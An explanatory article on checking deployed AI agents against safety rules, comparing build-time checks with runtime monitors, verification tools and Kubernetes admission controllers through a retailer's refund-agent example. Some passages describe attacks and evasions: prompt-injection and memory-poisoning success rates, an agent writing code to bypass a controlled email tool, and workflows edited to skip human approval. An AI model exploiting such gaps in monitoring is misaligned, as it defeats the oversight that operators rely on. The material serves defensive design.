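# Build-time versus continuous enforcement of safety constraints on deployed AI agents

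## What is the difference between checking an agent once and checking it continuously?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as sending an email or changing a database record. Organisations that deploy agents limit them with constraints, which are statements of what an agent may or may not do. A company can check an agent against its constraints only when someone creates, edits or publishes it, which is called a build-time check. It can also repeat the check while the agent runs, on a schedule or before each action, which is called continuous enforcement.

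For a rule about the agent's fixed settings, checking once and checking continuously give the same result as long as nothing changes. But rules, agents, and the systems they work on all change. Some rules also concern particular actions, which the agent has not yet taken at build time.

### The parts and the life of an agent

The model is only one part of a deployed agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists the instructions (plain-language text that sets the agent's role and limits), the memory of earlier interactions, the tools, and the controls and logs around them. An agent that works on other systems also needs credentials, commonly digital tokens that it presents to a service to show what it may do.

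These parts change at different speeds, and different people change them. An engineer edits the instructions, memory grows with every conversation, and a tool's owner can alter what the tool does without touching the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that begins to forward data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. A check of the agent's tool list would not detect this change.

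An agent's lifecycle looks much like that of an employee's computer account. WSO2, which sells identity-management software, lists the stages as creating an identity, issuing credentials, assigning roles, deployment, monitoring, and deactivation or deletion. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, takes an agent from pilot to production, then to "deprecated" (no new integrations) and finally to "decommissioned", with explicit criteria, approvals and validation gates at each transition. These gates work like build-time checks because they apply when the agent moves from one stage to the next. An agent that works well can stay in production for a long time without reaching another gate.

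### Five moments at which a check can happen

Suppose a retailer publishes a refund agent on 1 March that may refund up to 500 euros and email customers. On 1 June the retailer lowers the limit to 200 euros and requires a person's approval for any email to an address outside the company. Nobody edits the agent, and on 2 June it is about to refund 350 euros for a returned coat and email the customer about it. Whether the refund goes through depends on when the retailer's systems check the agent.

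When the agent is published, a check can use everything the retailer has on file about it, including its instructions, list of tools, configured limit, owner's name, and any test results. An admission controller, which accepts or rejects a request to create or change something before the platform stores it, can run such a check. No customer has written in yet, so the check has no refund to examine.

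A check at the start of a session can use the agent as it stands that day, the current rules, the time, and the user the agent will act for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that the checking system store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the agent's definition that changes whenever the definition does, at registration and recompute it at the start of each task. A mismatch shows that someone, possibly the agent itself, has changed the definition. This helps against tampering, but the refund agent's hash still matches on 2 June because the retailer changed the rule, not the agent. A session check helps here only if it also loads the new limit, for instance by issuing credentials with a ceiling of 200 euros. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a session or a set time, and issuing them is a regular opportunity to load the current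 limit.

A sweep is a periodic re-check of everything already deployed against the current rules. It can draw on the stored definition of every agent and the logs of what each has done since the last sweep, but it cannot check what an agent will do next. Kaptein and colleagues note that a check which works only from logs can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, and that it may be the only option when another company runs the agent and exposes only its logs. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, periodically reviews actions rather than agents. Its agent handles about 60 percent of internal IT tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. Dayos limits this review to fully reversible work such as password resets, where a mistake found late can still be repaired, unlike an email that has already reached a customer.

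A check at each tool call has the proposed action itself: this customer, this order, 350 euros. The component that carries it out is a runtime policy engine, and Kaptein and colleagues give it four inputs:

- the agent's identity and registered details
- the path of steps it has taken so far
- the proposed next action
- a shared record of facts that no single agent's history contains, such as which agents have opened which data

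The path is included because some violations appear only in a sequence of actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer database and permission to send email, but doing one after the other may still leak data. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in another of IMDA's case studies, is adding this kind of layer before it enables its more autonomous agents.

Of the eight example policies in Kaptein and colleagues' paper, only three can be checked before a task starts: the hash check, a check that the agent's documentation is complete, and a restriction to permitted hours. Even the hours check can miss a violation, because a task that starts at 16:55 passes a rule that ends work at 17:00 and can then run past it. Kaptein and colleagues also suggest that policies which depend only on the agent can be checked once, at deployment or at task start. This works only while the policy stays the same.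 The refund agent's configured limit depends only on the agent, but the result of a check on 1 March is wrong by 2 June because the policy has changed.

There may be a further delay between a tool call and its effect. For example, a payment service can hold a refund in a queue overnight. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit boundary as the last point at which the system can withhold an effect. A refund reaches this boundary when the payment service books the transfer, and an email reaches it when the mail server hands the message on. A check there can compare the exact effect, including its amount and recipient, with the approvals and records in force at that instant. For a refund, the check and the booking must form a single indivisible step, or an approval could lapse between them. This requires the cooperation of the payment service's operator,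 which may be another company.

### The refund agent on 2 June

Suppose the retailer had only one of these checks and loaded the new limit into it on 1 June. Here is what would happen to three refunds of 350 euros, each due for payment on 2 June.

| Only check in place | Agent requests the refund on 2 June, in a new session | Agent requests it on 2 June, in a session open since 31 May | Agent requested it on 31 May, and the payment is still in the queue |
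|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Goes out | Goes out | Goes out |
| Session start | Stops | Goes out | Goes out |
| Nightly sweep | Stops, if the sweep lowered the agent's limit overnight | Stops only if the open session picks up the lower limit | Goes out |
| Each tool call | Stops | Stops | Goes out |
| Commit point | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The table is not a ranking. The payment service receives an amount and an account number but not normally the conversation history, so a rule about sequences of actions is hard to apply there. Santos-Grueiro states that the guarantee at the commit point excludes any fact the policy omits and any effect that takes another route. It is also unclear whether the refund in the last column should stop. The agent requested it when the limit was still 500 euros, and the customer may already have heard that the money is coming. A check at the commit point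 lets the retailer apply the new rule to work already under way, but the retailer still has to decide whether to do so.

The email rule is harder to check in advance than the limit. The limit is a number that can be set in a configuration file or a credential, but an approval applies to one particular email, which hasn't been written when the session starts. A check at publication could confirm that the agent's workflow contains an approval step, and a check at the start of a session could remove the email tool altogether. Only a check at the tool call or later can establish that a person has approved that message to that customer.

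### Where the distinction comes from

Computer scientists had already met this problem on shared machines by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of a check and reusing it, because when someone's authority changes, the system has to find and update every remembered result.

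A publication check is a remembered result that is reused many times. On 1 March the retailer decided that refunds of up to 500 euros were acceptable, and every refund since has relied on that decision. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that correcting a remembered result can do harm. When an owner withdraws access to a file that somebody is using, letting the person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work.

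The principle is harder to apply to agents because "every access" is no longer easy to list. Zhou and Zhang point out that a single agent action can affect tools, other agents and external services, each with its own boundary. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not automatically allowed to send it to anyone.

The formal separation of the two kinds of check came in 2004. Access control had until then mostly treated a right as something that a user holds until somebody revokes it, with one decision before access begins and none afterwards. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, added decisions during use. In their notation *s* is a subject (here the agent), *o* an object (the customer's order), *r* a right (to refund), and ATT stands for the attributes of the subject or the object, such as a role, a price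 or a remaining balance. The rule for authorization before use is:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

If the system allows the use, then the test preA must have come out true. The arrow makes the test necessary but not sufficient, so a designer can add further requirements. Authorization during use takes two lines:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ true

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ not onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

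The first line requires no test before use begins. The second stops the use as soon as the ongoing test, onA, fails. Park and Sandhu expect most real systems to test both before and during use, since it makes little sense to watch for a certificate being withdrawn if nobody checked it at the start.

The model's other novelty is that attributes can change as a result of access. In one example, a reader with prepaid credit may open an e-book if the credit covers the price, which the system then deducts. A daily refund budget would work the same way. Each refund reduces what is left, so a check that passed in the morning can fail in the afternoon even though the rules haven't changed.

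Usage control fits the refund agent well, with two reservations. First, Park and Sandhu treat onA as a condition that must hold all the time, but they observe that actual systems will test it at intervals or when some event occurs, and they leave the length of those intervals to the implementer. Second, they leave administration for later work. The retailer's decision of 1 June is administration because a person changed the limit, and the model does not describe how that change reaches the running agent.

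*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty. An agent's general permission to call a function can remain valid after its decision to call it in a particular case is out of date. On 2 June, the refund agent is still allowed to issue refunds in general, but it is no longer allowed to issue this one.

### Two gaps

The grandfathering gap is the set of agents that still run under old rules after an organisation adopts new ones, and the length of time they do so. If the retailer checks agents only at publication, the gap starts on 1 June and lasts until somebody edits or withdraws the agent. If a nightly sweep finds and corrects outdated agents, the gap lasts at most a day for new sessions. A retailer with forty agents published under the old limit has all forty in the gap, and each may leave it on a different date.

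The gap between time of check and time of use is the interval between testing a condition and acting on the result, during which the condition may stop being true. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, find this gap between an agent's successive tool calls, when one call reads some state and the next depends on that state being unchanged. They labelled 66 realistic tasks by hand and judged 56 of them vulnerable. In one test environment, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds.

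The time between a check and the action it permits can be much longer when an approval waits for a payment run. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that approves a claim of 4,800 dollars under a rule that sends claims of 5,000 dollars or more to a senior reviewer. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at 7,200 dollars. The approval was correct when the agent gave it and no rule has changed since, but the new estimate is above the threshold for senior review.

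The grandfathering gap opens when a rule changes, and it affects every agent still working under the old rule. The gap between check and use occurs within a single action and can open even when no rule has changed. The two gaps can overlap, as they do for the refund that the agent requested on 31 May and that is still in the payment service's queue on 2 June.

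## What can a check before release establish, and what can it not?

A check before release can establish whether an agent meets constraints that depend only on its fixed parts, such as its tools, permissions and workflow. The result holds as long as those parts stay the same. Other constraints depend on how the agent uses its tools.

Suppose the refund agent can open the retailer's confidential fraud file on a customer and can also send email. The retailer wants the agent not to email anyone outside the company once it has read a fraud file.

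### Constraints that hold by construction

An agent without an email tool cannot call one, whatever the model writes, because the platform has no such tool to run. The retailer can establish this before release by reading the tool list. Kaptein and colleagues count removing a tool as genuine enforcement, since it cuts off every path that contains the action. The retailer could satisfy its rule by removing either the email tool or access to fraud files. But the agent needs email to tell customers that their money is coming, and it may pay known fraudsters if it can't see the fraud files.

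The guarantee also requires that the agent have no other way to send a message. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to run code could write a function to send email directly, bypassing the tool the company controls. A tool that fills in web forms might also let the agent send messages. The retailer therefore has to check what each tool can do, which takes more work than checking whether its name includes "email".

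A sentence in the agent's instructions gives much weaker assurance. A check at publication can confirm that the instructions forbid emailing confidential data, but the instructions only make a violation less likely and can't block the email if the model proposes it anyway.

If the retailer keeps both permissions, the rule becomes a constraint on behaviour. The agent may read fraud files and send email, and the rule restricts only the order in which it does these things.

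### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches a program one step at a time and stops it when the next step would break the policy. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

Let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. Let τ be a finite execution, and Π the set of all executions a program can produce. P is the policy, and P̂ is the test that the monitor applies to a single execution. A monitor can enforce P only if three conditions hold:

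P(Π) ⇔ for every σ in Π, P̂(σ)

not P̂(τ) ⇒ for every σ, not P̂(τσ)

not P̂(σ) ⇒ for some i, not P̂(σ[..i])

The first condition is that whether an execution complies with the policy depends on that execution alone. The second is that later steps cannot undo a violation, which matters because the program might stop at any point. The third is that every execution that violates the policy does so after finitely many steps, since otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could intervene. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning it requires that some "bad thing" never happens.

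The email rule meets them. Schneider's first example is almost the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", which he enforces with a two-state automaton. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. It has no transition for a send from that second state, so an attempt to send stops the program. A monitor for the refund agent would need to store one bit per task, recording whether the agent has opened a fraud file.

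Other reasonable policies fail these conditions. For example, "Every customer who returns a coat eventually gets a refund" breaks the third, because at any finite point the refund may still come. Adding a deadline helps only if the monitor can stop whatever the deadline counts. A monitor can enforce a limit of 50 steps by halting the program, but it cannot enforce a limit of one hour this way, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

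The retailer's real goal, that outside emails reveal nothing from the fraud file, is also out of reach. Whether an email reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the file had said something else. No single execution contains that comparison, so the goal fails the first condition. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter policy. The email rule is one such policy, and it would block "your coat has arrived" even though that message reveals nothing from the file.

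A monitor that can change a program's actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Theorists model such a monitor as an edit automaton, which can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. Suppose each refund must come with a confirmation email. A history with a refund and no email yet breaks this rule, but the next step could repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. An editing monitor can enforce the rule by holding the refund until the agent asks to send the email, then releasing both. This works only if the monitor controls the payment and the agent can continue without seeing the payment's result.

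### What an analysis before the run can decide

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two methods that act before a program runs. One is static analysis, which must accept or reject the program in finite time. They show that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some algorithm always returns the right answer. "The program halts within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the analysis can try every input up to that length.

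No algorithm can determine for every program whether it obeys the email rule. Given any program that neither reads files nor sends email, we can add instructions at its end to read a file and then send an email. The new program breaks the rule if and only if the original one halts. An algorithm that could check the rule for every program could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

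A monitor avoids the problem by waiting until the send is about to happen. In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, monitors can enforce everything that static analysis can, since a monitor could run the same analysis when the program loads. This assumes that both have the same information. An analysis that has the source code may be able to enforce policies that a monitor with only the compiled program cannot. Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory by showing that Schneider's conditions admit some policies that no real monitor can enforce, even if the test is also required to be computable.

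A static analysis can still prevent violations of an undecidable rule by enforcing a stricter one, but it will then reject some harmless programs. For example, taking away an agent's email tool blocks harmless emails as well as prohibited ones.

The other method is program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy, without changing how compliant programs behave. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. No monitor can enforce this policy exactly, but a rewriter can alter the program so that every directory listing omits the file. The retailer could similarly change the agent's file tool to return only "refund" or "refer to a person" instead of the notes. The agent could then send email freely, though the verdict would still reveal a little about the file.

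### From programs to agents

Schneider's limits on monitors also apply to agents, because his model makes no assumption about what produces the steps, and an agent's tool calls form a sequence just as a program's operations do. His practical warning applies too. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending and "read" every way of reading, and he notes that some of these may lie deep inside the system. An agent can also receive confidential text without reading a file, for instance when a colleague pastes it into a support ticket. If the monitor clears its one bit after each session while the agent keeps its memory, the agent can read a fraud file on Monday and email its contents on Tuesday.

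The results on static analysis apply less directly to agents. A model with fixed weights, a limited context and a cap on its number of steps has only finitely many possible runs, so the halting problem is no obstacle in principle. In practice, nobody can test them all, and there is no known way to determine from a model's weights what it will do on every input. An analyst can find a conventional program's possible next steps in its code. In an agent, as Zhou and Zhang describe, the model composes the control flow during the run, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. A customer's email can therefore influence which tool the agent calls next.

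Kaptein and colleagues build their framework around such path-dependent constraints. From the four inputs of their runtime policy engine, each policy computes the probability that the proposed action is a violation. In one of their examples, an external message scores the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched, divided by the top of the scale. If a fraud file has sensitivity 3 out of 4, an outside email after reading it scores 0.75. The scores π of all policies then combine into

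v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)...

so a further policy with a score of 0.2 would raise the total to 0.8. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies fail independently, which is doubtful when several of them judge the same email. The 0.75 is also a ratio of labels and not a measured frequency. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of risk as an open problem and report no experiments.

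They conclude that any policy which depends on earlier steps can only be enforced at run time. This holds for an agent that keeps both permissions and chooses its own path, but not in general. The retailer can rule out the forbidden sequence by removing a tool. It can also fix the path instead of letting the model choose it, so that a check before release can cover the path as well.

### What verification tools achieve

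Many developers build agents as workflow graphs. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and the edges show which steps may follow it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks them without running the agent. The tool treats the model as a component that might take any edge open to it.

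One check tests whether a person must approve before the agent reaches a sensitive tool. Agentproof deletes all human nodes from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path avoids approval, and Agentproof shows the developer that path. For rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton and searches all reachable pairs of a node and an automaton state. With Schneider's two-state automaton, a graph of 12 nodes has at most 24 pairs. If the search never reaches "send email" in the state "file read", no path through the graph breaks the rule.

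This guarantee covers paths the agent may never take. Suppose the refund workflow has a branch that skips the email whenever the agent has opened a fraud file. Agentproof ignores the branch's condition, so it would report a violation that cannot happen. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often these false alarms occur.

The rule language also limits what a check can establish. Agentproof's language has seven forms, and none of them directly expresses "never send after reading". The nearest is "never read, or never send", which also forbids the agent from sending an email and then opening the file. Another form, "a draft must lead to a review", is violated only if a second draft comes before the review, so an agent that drafts one email and sends it unreviewed would pass. Xavier and colleagues could express all 15 policies they tested, but they wrote the policies themselves and acknowledge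 that this favoured rules that fit the language.

Agentproof's developers tested it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with known faults included. It found structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, in 5 workflows. It also found that 10 had no human approval step, though some of those arguably needed none. These results show that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are in real agents. In one framework, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step called "manager review".

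Before release, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a plain-language request, such as a ban on email to outside addresses, into a short policy program and a set of formal conditions that the program must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs tests, and then uses a program verifier to prove that the program meets the conditions. After release, the program checks each action the agent proposes.

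The proof therefore covers the rule's code, not the agent. For the retailer, it could establish that the code always refuses when "fraud file read" is true and the recipient is outside the company. At run time, however, another language model fills in those two values from the agent's records. If it overlooks the fraud file, the proven code will allow the email. A language model also writes the formal conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues say the user must check them by hand.

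On a benchmark of attacks, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate against agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9 percent to zero. A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action complied, also reached zero, but agents completed only 40.2 percent of their legitimate tasks with it, compared with 63.3 percent with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark results cannot be used to measure what the proof contributes to security.

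The same tests show the value of a monitor that can do more than stop the program. When the monitor ended the whole task at each violation, it blocked every attack, but the agents completed no tasks. The 63.3 percent came from blocking only the suspicious tool call and telling the agent why, so that it could plan again.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe agent behaviour. Dantas and colleagues judge that static methods offer sound guarantees before deployment, but only for finite workflows laid out in advance, while most deployed agents make their plans as they go. Runtime methods can handle such plans, but their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The reviewers found no single method that is sound and complete, scales to long tasks, captures the intended meaning of the rules and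 leaves the agent useful.

Dantas and colleagues see writing specifications as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax 96.1 percent of the time but the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. A verifier that works from a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan. The benchmark covers planning problems, not company policies, so the retailer's error rate could be quite different. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims. One of the seven is that static checks find defects in workflow graphs in under a second, a claim that rests on Agentproof alone.

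### What early checks do better

Although monitors can enforce more policies in theory, Hamlen and colleagues do not recommend them for every case. A monitor usually slows the program down, whereas a check before the run does not delay any action. Agentproof took about a tenth of a second to check a graph of 5,000 nodes, far larger than the 5 to 12 nodes in its test workflows, and it has to run only once per version.

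Early checks can also find faults on paths that testing may miss. Xavier and colleagues describe an email agent whose developer added a drafting step for ordinary messages but forgot to connect it to the sending step. A monitor would never report this, because nothing forbidden happens, and a tester would notice it only by trying to send an ordinary message. Agentproof reports the path to the dead end while the developer is still working on the graph.

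A monitor may also act too late to prevent harm. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer, opens the fraud file to record the payment, and then tries to send the confirmation. A monitor would correctly block the email, but the money would already be gone and the customer would get no confirmation. Each step before the email was allowed, so the monitor would not have intervened sooner. Hamlen and colleagues note that recovering from a violation found during a run may require undoing partly completed work. A check of the workflow before release would show that the email always comes after the file read, and the developer could move the email before it.

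### What can change after a sound check

The result of a check before release can be correct at the time and later become unreliable, because it depends on facts that may change even if no one edits the agent.

| What changes | What the check on 1 March relied on | How the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | Tests of the old model | The new model follows a planted instruction that the old one ignored |
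| A tool's behaviour or description | The reviewer's understanding of the tool | The email tool starts to copy messages to another company |
| The data | Labels that mark confidential files | Staff start to write fraud notes in ordinary order records |
| The user's rights | The role of the employee the agent works for | The employee moves to a team that may not see fraud files |
| The rules | The limits in force that day | The retailer lowers the refund limit on 1 June |

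Miculicich and colleagues ran the same attacks on undefended agents with different models and found that success rates depended heavily on the model. When the attacker added instructions directly to the prompt, 92.5 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 31.3 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. When the attacker planted text in the agent's memory, 2.8 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. A company that switched from either model to the other would therefore reduce one risk and increase the other, and its earlier tests would not have measured the new level of either. Two versions of the same model may differ less than these two models do. Leaving out a tool, such as email, restricts the agent whichever model it uses.

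The workflow itself can also change. Xavier and colleagues warn that some frameworks let a running agent add other agents to its team or alter the rules for moving between steps, and that Agentproof's guarantees may then no longer hold unless it checks the new graph. An attacker who can edit a shared workflow library could also add a branch that bypasses a human approval, although Xavier and colleagues knew of no such attack on agent workflows when they wrote. Rechecking every new version would address this risk, provided the attacker cannot also alter the checking tool.

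Changes to the user's rights are harder to contain because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a cached result can remain after the user loses access to its source. If the employee's agent has already stored a summary of a fraud file, removing access to the file does not delete the summary.

For tools, signed and versioned definitions are a partial remedy. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a scheme in which a tool's provider signs each version of the definition, including the permissions the tool needs. The signature ties the definition to its provider, and the version number distinguishes it from later ones. A platform that records which version its reviewers approved can refuse a different one until they have reviewed it. If the email tool's new definition asks for access to the customer database, the retailer would learn of this before the refund agent uses the new version.

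The signature covers the tool's definition, not the code that runs on the provider's servers. A provider could start copying messages elsewhere without changing the definition, and the old signature would remain valid. A provider could also sign a harmful new version. ETDI relies on the services that the tool calls to enforce its declared permissions, so it limits the damage only where those services check them.

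## How do admission controllers work, and why do they leave running software alone?

An admission controller acts on requests to create or change something, but software that is already running can keep working without such a request. A new rule therefore usually does not affect running software until somebody edits or replaces that software. The best-known admission controllers are part of Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, monitors and replaces programs across a group of machines. Many companies use it to run their server software, including AI agents.

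Kubernetes runs programs in pods. A pod holds one or more containers, and each container runs an image, which is a program packaged with the files it needs. Namespaces divide the system into named parts, for instance one per team. Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent as a pod in a namespace called "customer-service".

### One request from start to finish

To publish the agent, an engineer sends a request to the Kubernetes API server, which handles changes to the system's stored state. The Kubernetes documentation describes four stages:

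1. Authentication: the server establishes who sent the request, for example from a certificate or a token.
2. Authorization: the server decides whether this user may perform this action on this type of object in this namespace. It may consult several modules, and approval from any one of them is enough.
3. Admission: admission controllers examine the content of the object. Any one of them can reject the request.
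4. Storage: the server checks that the object is well formed and writes it to the object store. Other parts of Kubernetes then start the pod.

At the authorization stage, the server can check whether the engineer may create pods in "customer-service", but not whether this particular pod is acceptable. Admission controllers can also check the pod's image, its security settings and any other field in the object.

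Admission has two phases. Mutating controllers run first and may alter the object. One of them, AlwaysPullImages, changes every new pod so that the machine must fetch the image again with valid credentials instead of reusing a copy another team left there. Validating controllers then accept or reject the result. According to the Kubernetes reference pages, administrators can add their own rules through a webhook, which is a call to an outside service, or through a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which the API server evaluates itself.

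Admission controllers do not act on requests that only read something, so they cannot enforce constraints such as "no outside email after reading a fraud file". Even if the retailer kept its fraud files in Kubernetes, an admission controller would have no record that the agent had opened one. The refund agent can also answer customers and call the payment service without going through the API server. Once its pod is running, an admission controller does not check it until the API server receives another request concerning that pod.

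### How Pod Security Admission applies a rule

One built-in controller, Pod Security Admission, limits what a pod can do to the machine it runs on. Its design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), defines three levels of strictness: "privileged" (which restricts nothing), "baseline" and "restricted". An administrator chooses a level by labeling the namespace.

The controller can apply a level in three modes. Enforce mode rejects a pod that violates the level, audit mode admits the pod and logs the violation, and warn mode admits it and warns the user. A namespace can combine these modes. In an example from Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels*, the administrator enforces "baseline" while logging and warning about violations of "restricted", the stricter level they eventually want to enforce. The administrator can then see which new pods "restricted" would block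 before enforcing it.

Engineers usually don't create pods directly. They create a Deployment, which contains a pod template and the number of copies to run, and a Kubernetes component creates the pods from it. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains that the audit and warn modes also examine the template, whereas enforce mode examines only the resulting pods. According to the document, this is to support mutating controllers, which may still alter a pod after the server has stored its template. As a result, the API server can accept a Deployment and then refuse all of its pods.

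Each level's definition can change between Kubernetes releases, so an administrator can pin a namespace to the definition from a particular release. Without a pin, the namespace follows the latest definition. The current "restricted" level, for example, requires a setting that stops a program from gaining extra privileges. That setting did not exist before version 1.8, so a namespace pinned to the version 1.7 definition still admits pods that leave it out. Kubernetes keeps old definitions indefinitely. Pinning prevents an upgrade from changing the rules unexpectedly, but it extends the grandfathering gap to new pods, which can start under the old rule for as long as the pin remains.

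Administrators can also exempt particular users, namespaces or runtime classes (configurations for running containers). If the retailer exempts an engineer, the exemption covers pods she creates herself but not those that Kubernetes creates from her Deployment. Exempting the component that creates those pods would exempt everyone who can create a Deployment, so Kubernetes advises against it.

### What happens when the rule becomes stricter

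When an administrator changes the enforced level, Pod Security Admission tests the pods already in the namespace. It warns the administrator of any violations, but the pods keep running. The administrator can also run the same test without changing the level.

The test covers at most 3,000 pods, the documented limit for one namespace. To leave time for the rest of the request, it also stops after one second or half the request's remaining time, whichever is shorter. If it has not checked every pod, it warns the administrator. In the designers' benchmark, checking 3,000 pods took about 0.01 seconds, so the time limit should rarely matter.

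The designers required the controller to be safe to turn on in systems already in use, and they state that turning it on would not disrupt running pods. They give no further reason for leaving those pods alone. They say a stricter default level would be more secure, but they chose "privileged" because they wanted wide adoption first. The controller's predecessor, PodSecurityPolicy, rejected any pod that no policy covered, so administrators had to write policies for everything before turning it on. PodSecurityPolicy also had no trial mode.

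Some later changes to a running pod do trigger enforcement, as Kubernetes sets out:

| Change to a running pod | Does the controller enforce the current level? |
|---|---|
| A different container image | Yes |
| A new or altered ephemeral container, which engineers add temporarily, often for debugging | Yes |
| Settings in certain annotations that restrict what the program may ask of the operating system | Yes |
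| Other labels and annotations | No |
| The pod's time limit, or its share of processor and memory | No |
| A command that someone runs inside a container | No |

A new version of the refund agent's code comes as a new image, so it triggers a check. But if the agent reads its instructions from a database and calls a model that another company hosts, the retailer could rewrite the instructions, or the other company could replace the model, without any request to change the pod, so neither change would trigger a check.

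Pod Security Admission has no rule about refunds, so the retailer would need to write its own. Suppose the pod's settings include the refund limit, and on 1 June the retailer adds a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that rejects any new pod with a limit above 200 euros. The running pod keeps its limit of 500 euros. Only Pod Security Admission automatically tests existing pods, so the new rule does not even produce a warning. If the agent instead loads its limit from a database when it starts, the pod's settings contain no number for the admission controller to check.

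The old pod may run for weeks, until the machine under it fails one Saturday in July. Kubernetes tries to create a replacement from the old template, the API server refuses it, and the retailer has no refund agent. The rule takes effect at a time nobody chose, and the engineer on duty may know nothing about a change made in June. The API server sends the refusal to the component that requested the pod, so people may learn of it only from a log or an alert. Kubernetes therefore recommends monitoring the number of refused pods, since a rise can mean that a policy is stopping a component from creating the pods it needs.

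The retailer can avoid this by correcting the template on 1 June and replacing the pods that day, while the people who changed the rule are available. Replacing the pods restarts the agent, possibly in the middle of a conversation with a customer.

Another Kubernetes controller, DenyServiceExternalIPs, blocks new uses of a network setting that can let someone intercept traffic. According to Kubernetes, it likewise does not affect existing uses, although users may remove them.

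### Sweeps that report without stopping anything

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization service can require that every image carry an attestation, a signed statement that the image has passed some check, before it is admitted. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* states that a changed rule applies only to images deployed after the change, so pods already running continue even if the service would now block the same image. Google Cloud supplements this admission check with a sweep of running pods.

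Continuous validation, a separate feature, reviews the images of running pods at least every 24 hours. It logs each violation and repeats the entry at later reviews until the pod ends. It never terminates a pod, so a person or another program has to read the log and act.

The sweep can also find problems that arise when no rule has changed, such as a vulnerability discovered in an image since its deployment or an attestation that is no longer valid. When an engineer makes an emergency deployment using the override that Google Cloud calls "breakglass", Binary Authorization skips its check and logs the event once, whereas continuous validation keeps logging the pod for as long as it violates the policy.

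The administrator has to write the rule twice, because continuous validation policies cannot block deployments. If the retailer tightens its enforcement policy on 1 June and forgets the monitoring policy, the sweep will keep checking running pods against the old rule and report nothing. An earlier version used the enforcement policy for monitoring too, but that monitoring ended on 1 May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Legacy continuous validation deprecation and shutdown*.

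Continuous validation examines images, so it could help the retailer only if the refund limit were part of the agent's image. The retailer could then withdraw its attestation for the old image. Binary Authorization would block new deployments of that image, and continuous validation would log any pods still running it.

Gatekeeper, an admission controller from the Open Policy Agent project, applies the same constraints to new requests and to its sweep, which it calls an audit. In the package on Charmhub, a software catalogue, the audit runs every 60 seconds by default. It reports the total number of violations but lists at most 20. If the retailer had 40 agents with the old limit, the audit would report a total of 40 but name only 20 of them. Gatekeeper checks every minute rather than every day, as Google does, but the grandfathering gap stays open until someone replaces the agents.

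### Checking what an agent asks Kubernetes to do

Organisations can apply admission control to an agent's own deployment, as in the examples so far, or to each request the agent makes.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines the two in an architecture for agents that operate Kubernetes itself. Such an agent reads logs, restarts failing services and changes how many copies of a service are running. Its own pod must meet the "restricted" level, which blocks the most direct ways of taking over the machine. Each change the agent makes is a request to the API server, so an admission controller can check it as it would an engineer's.

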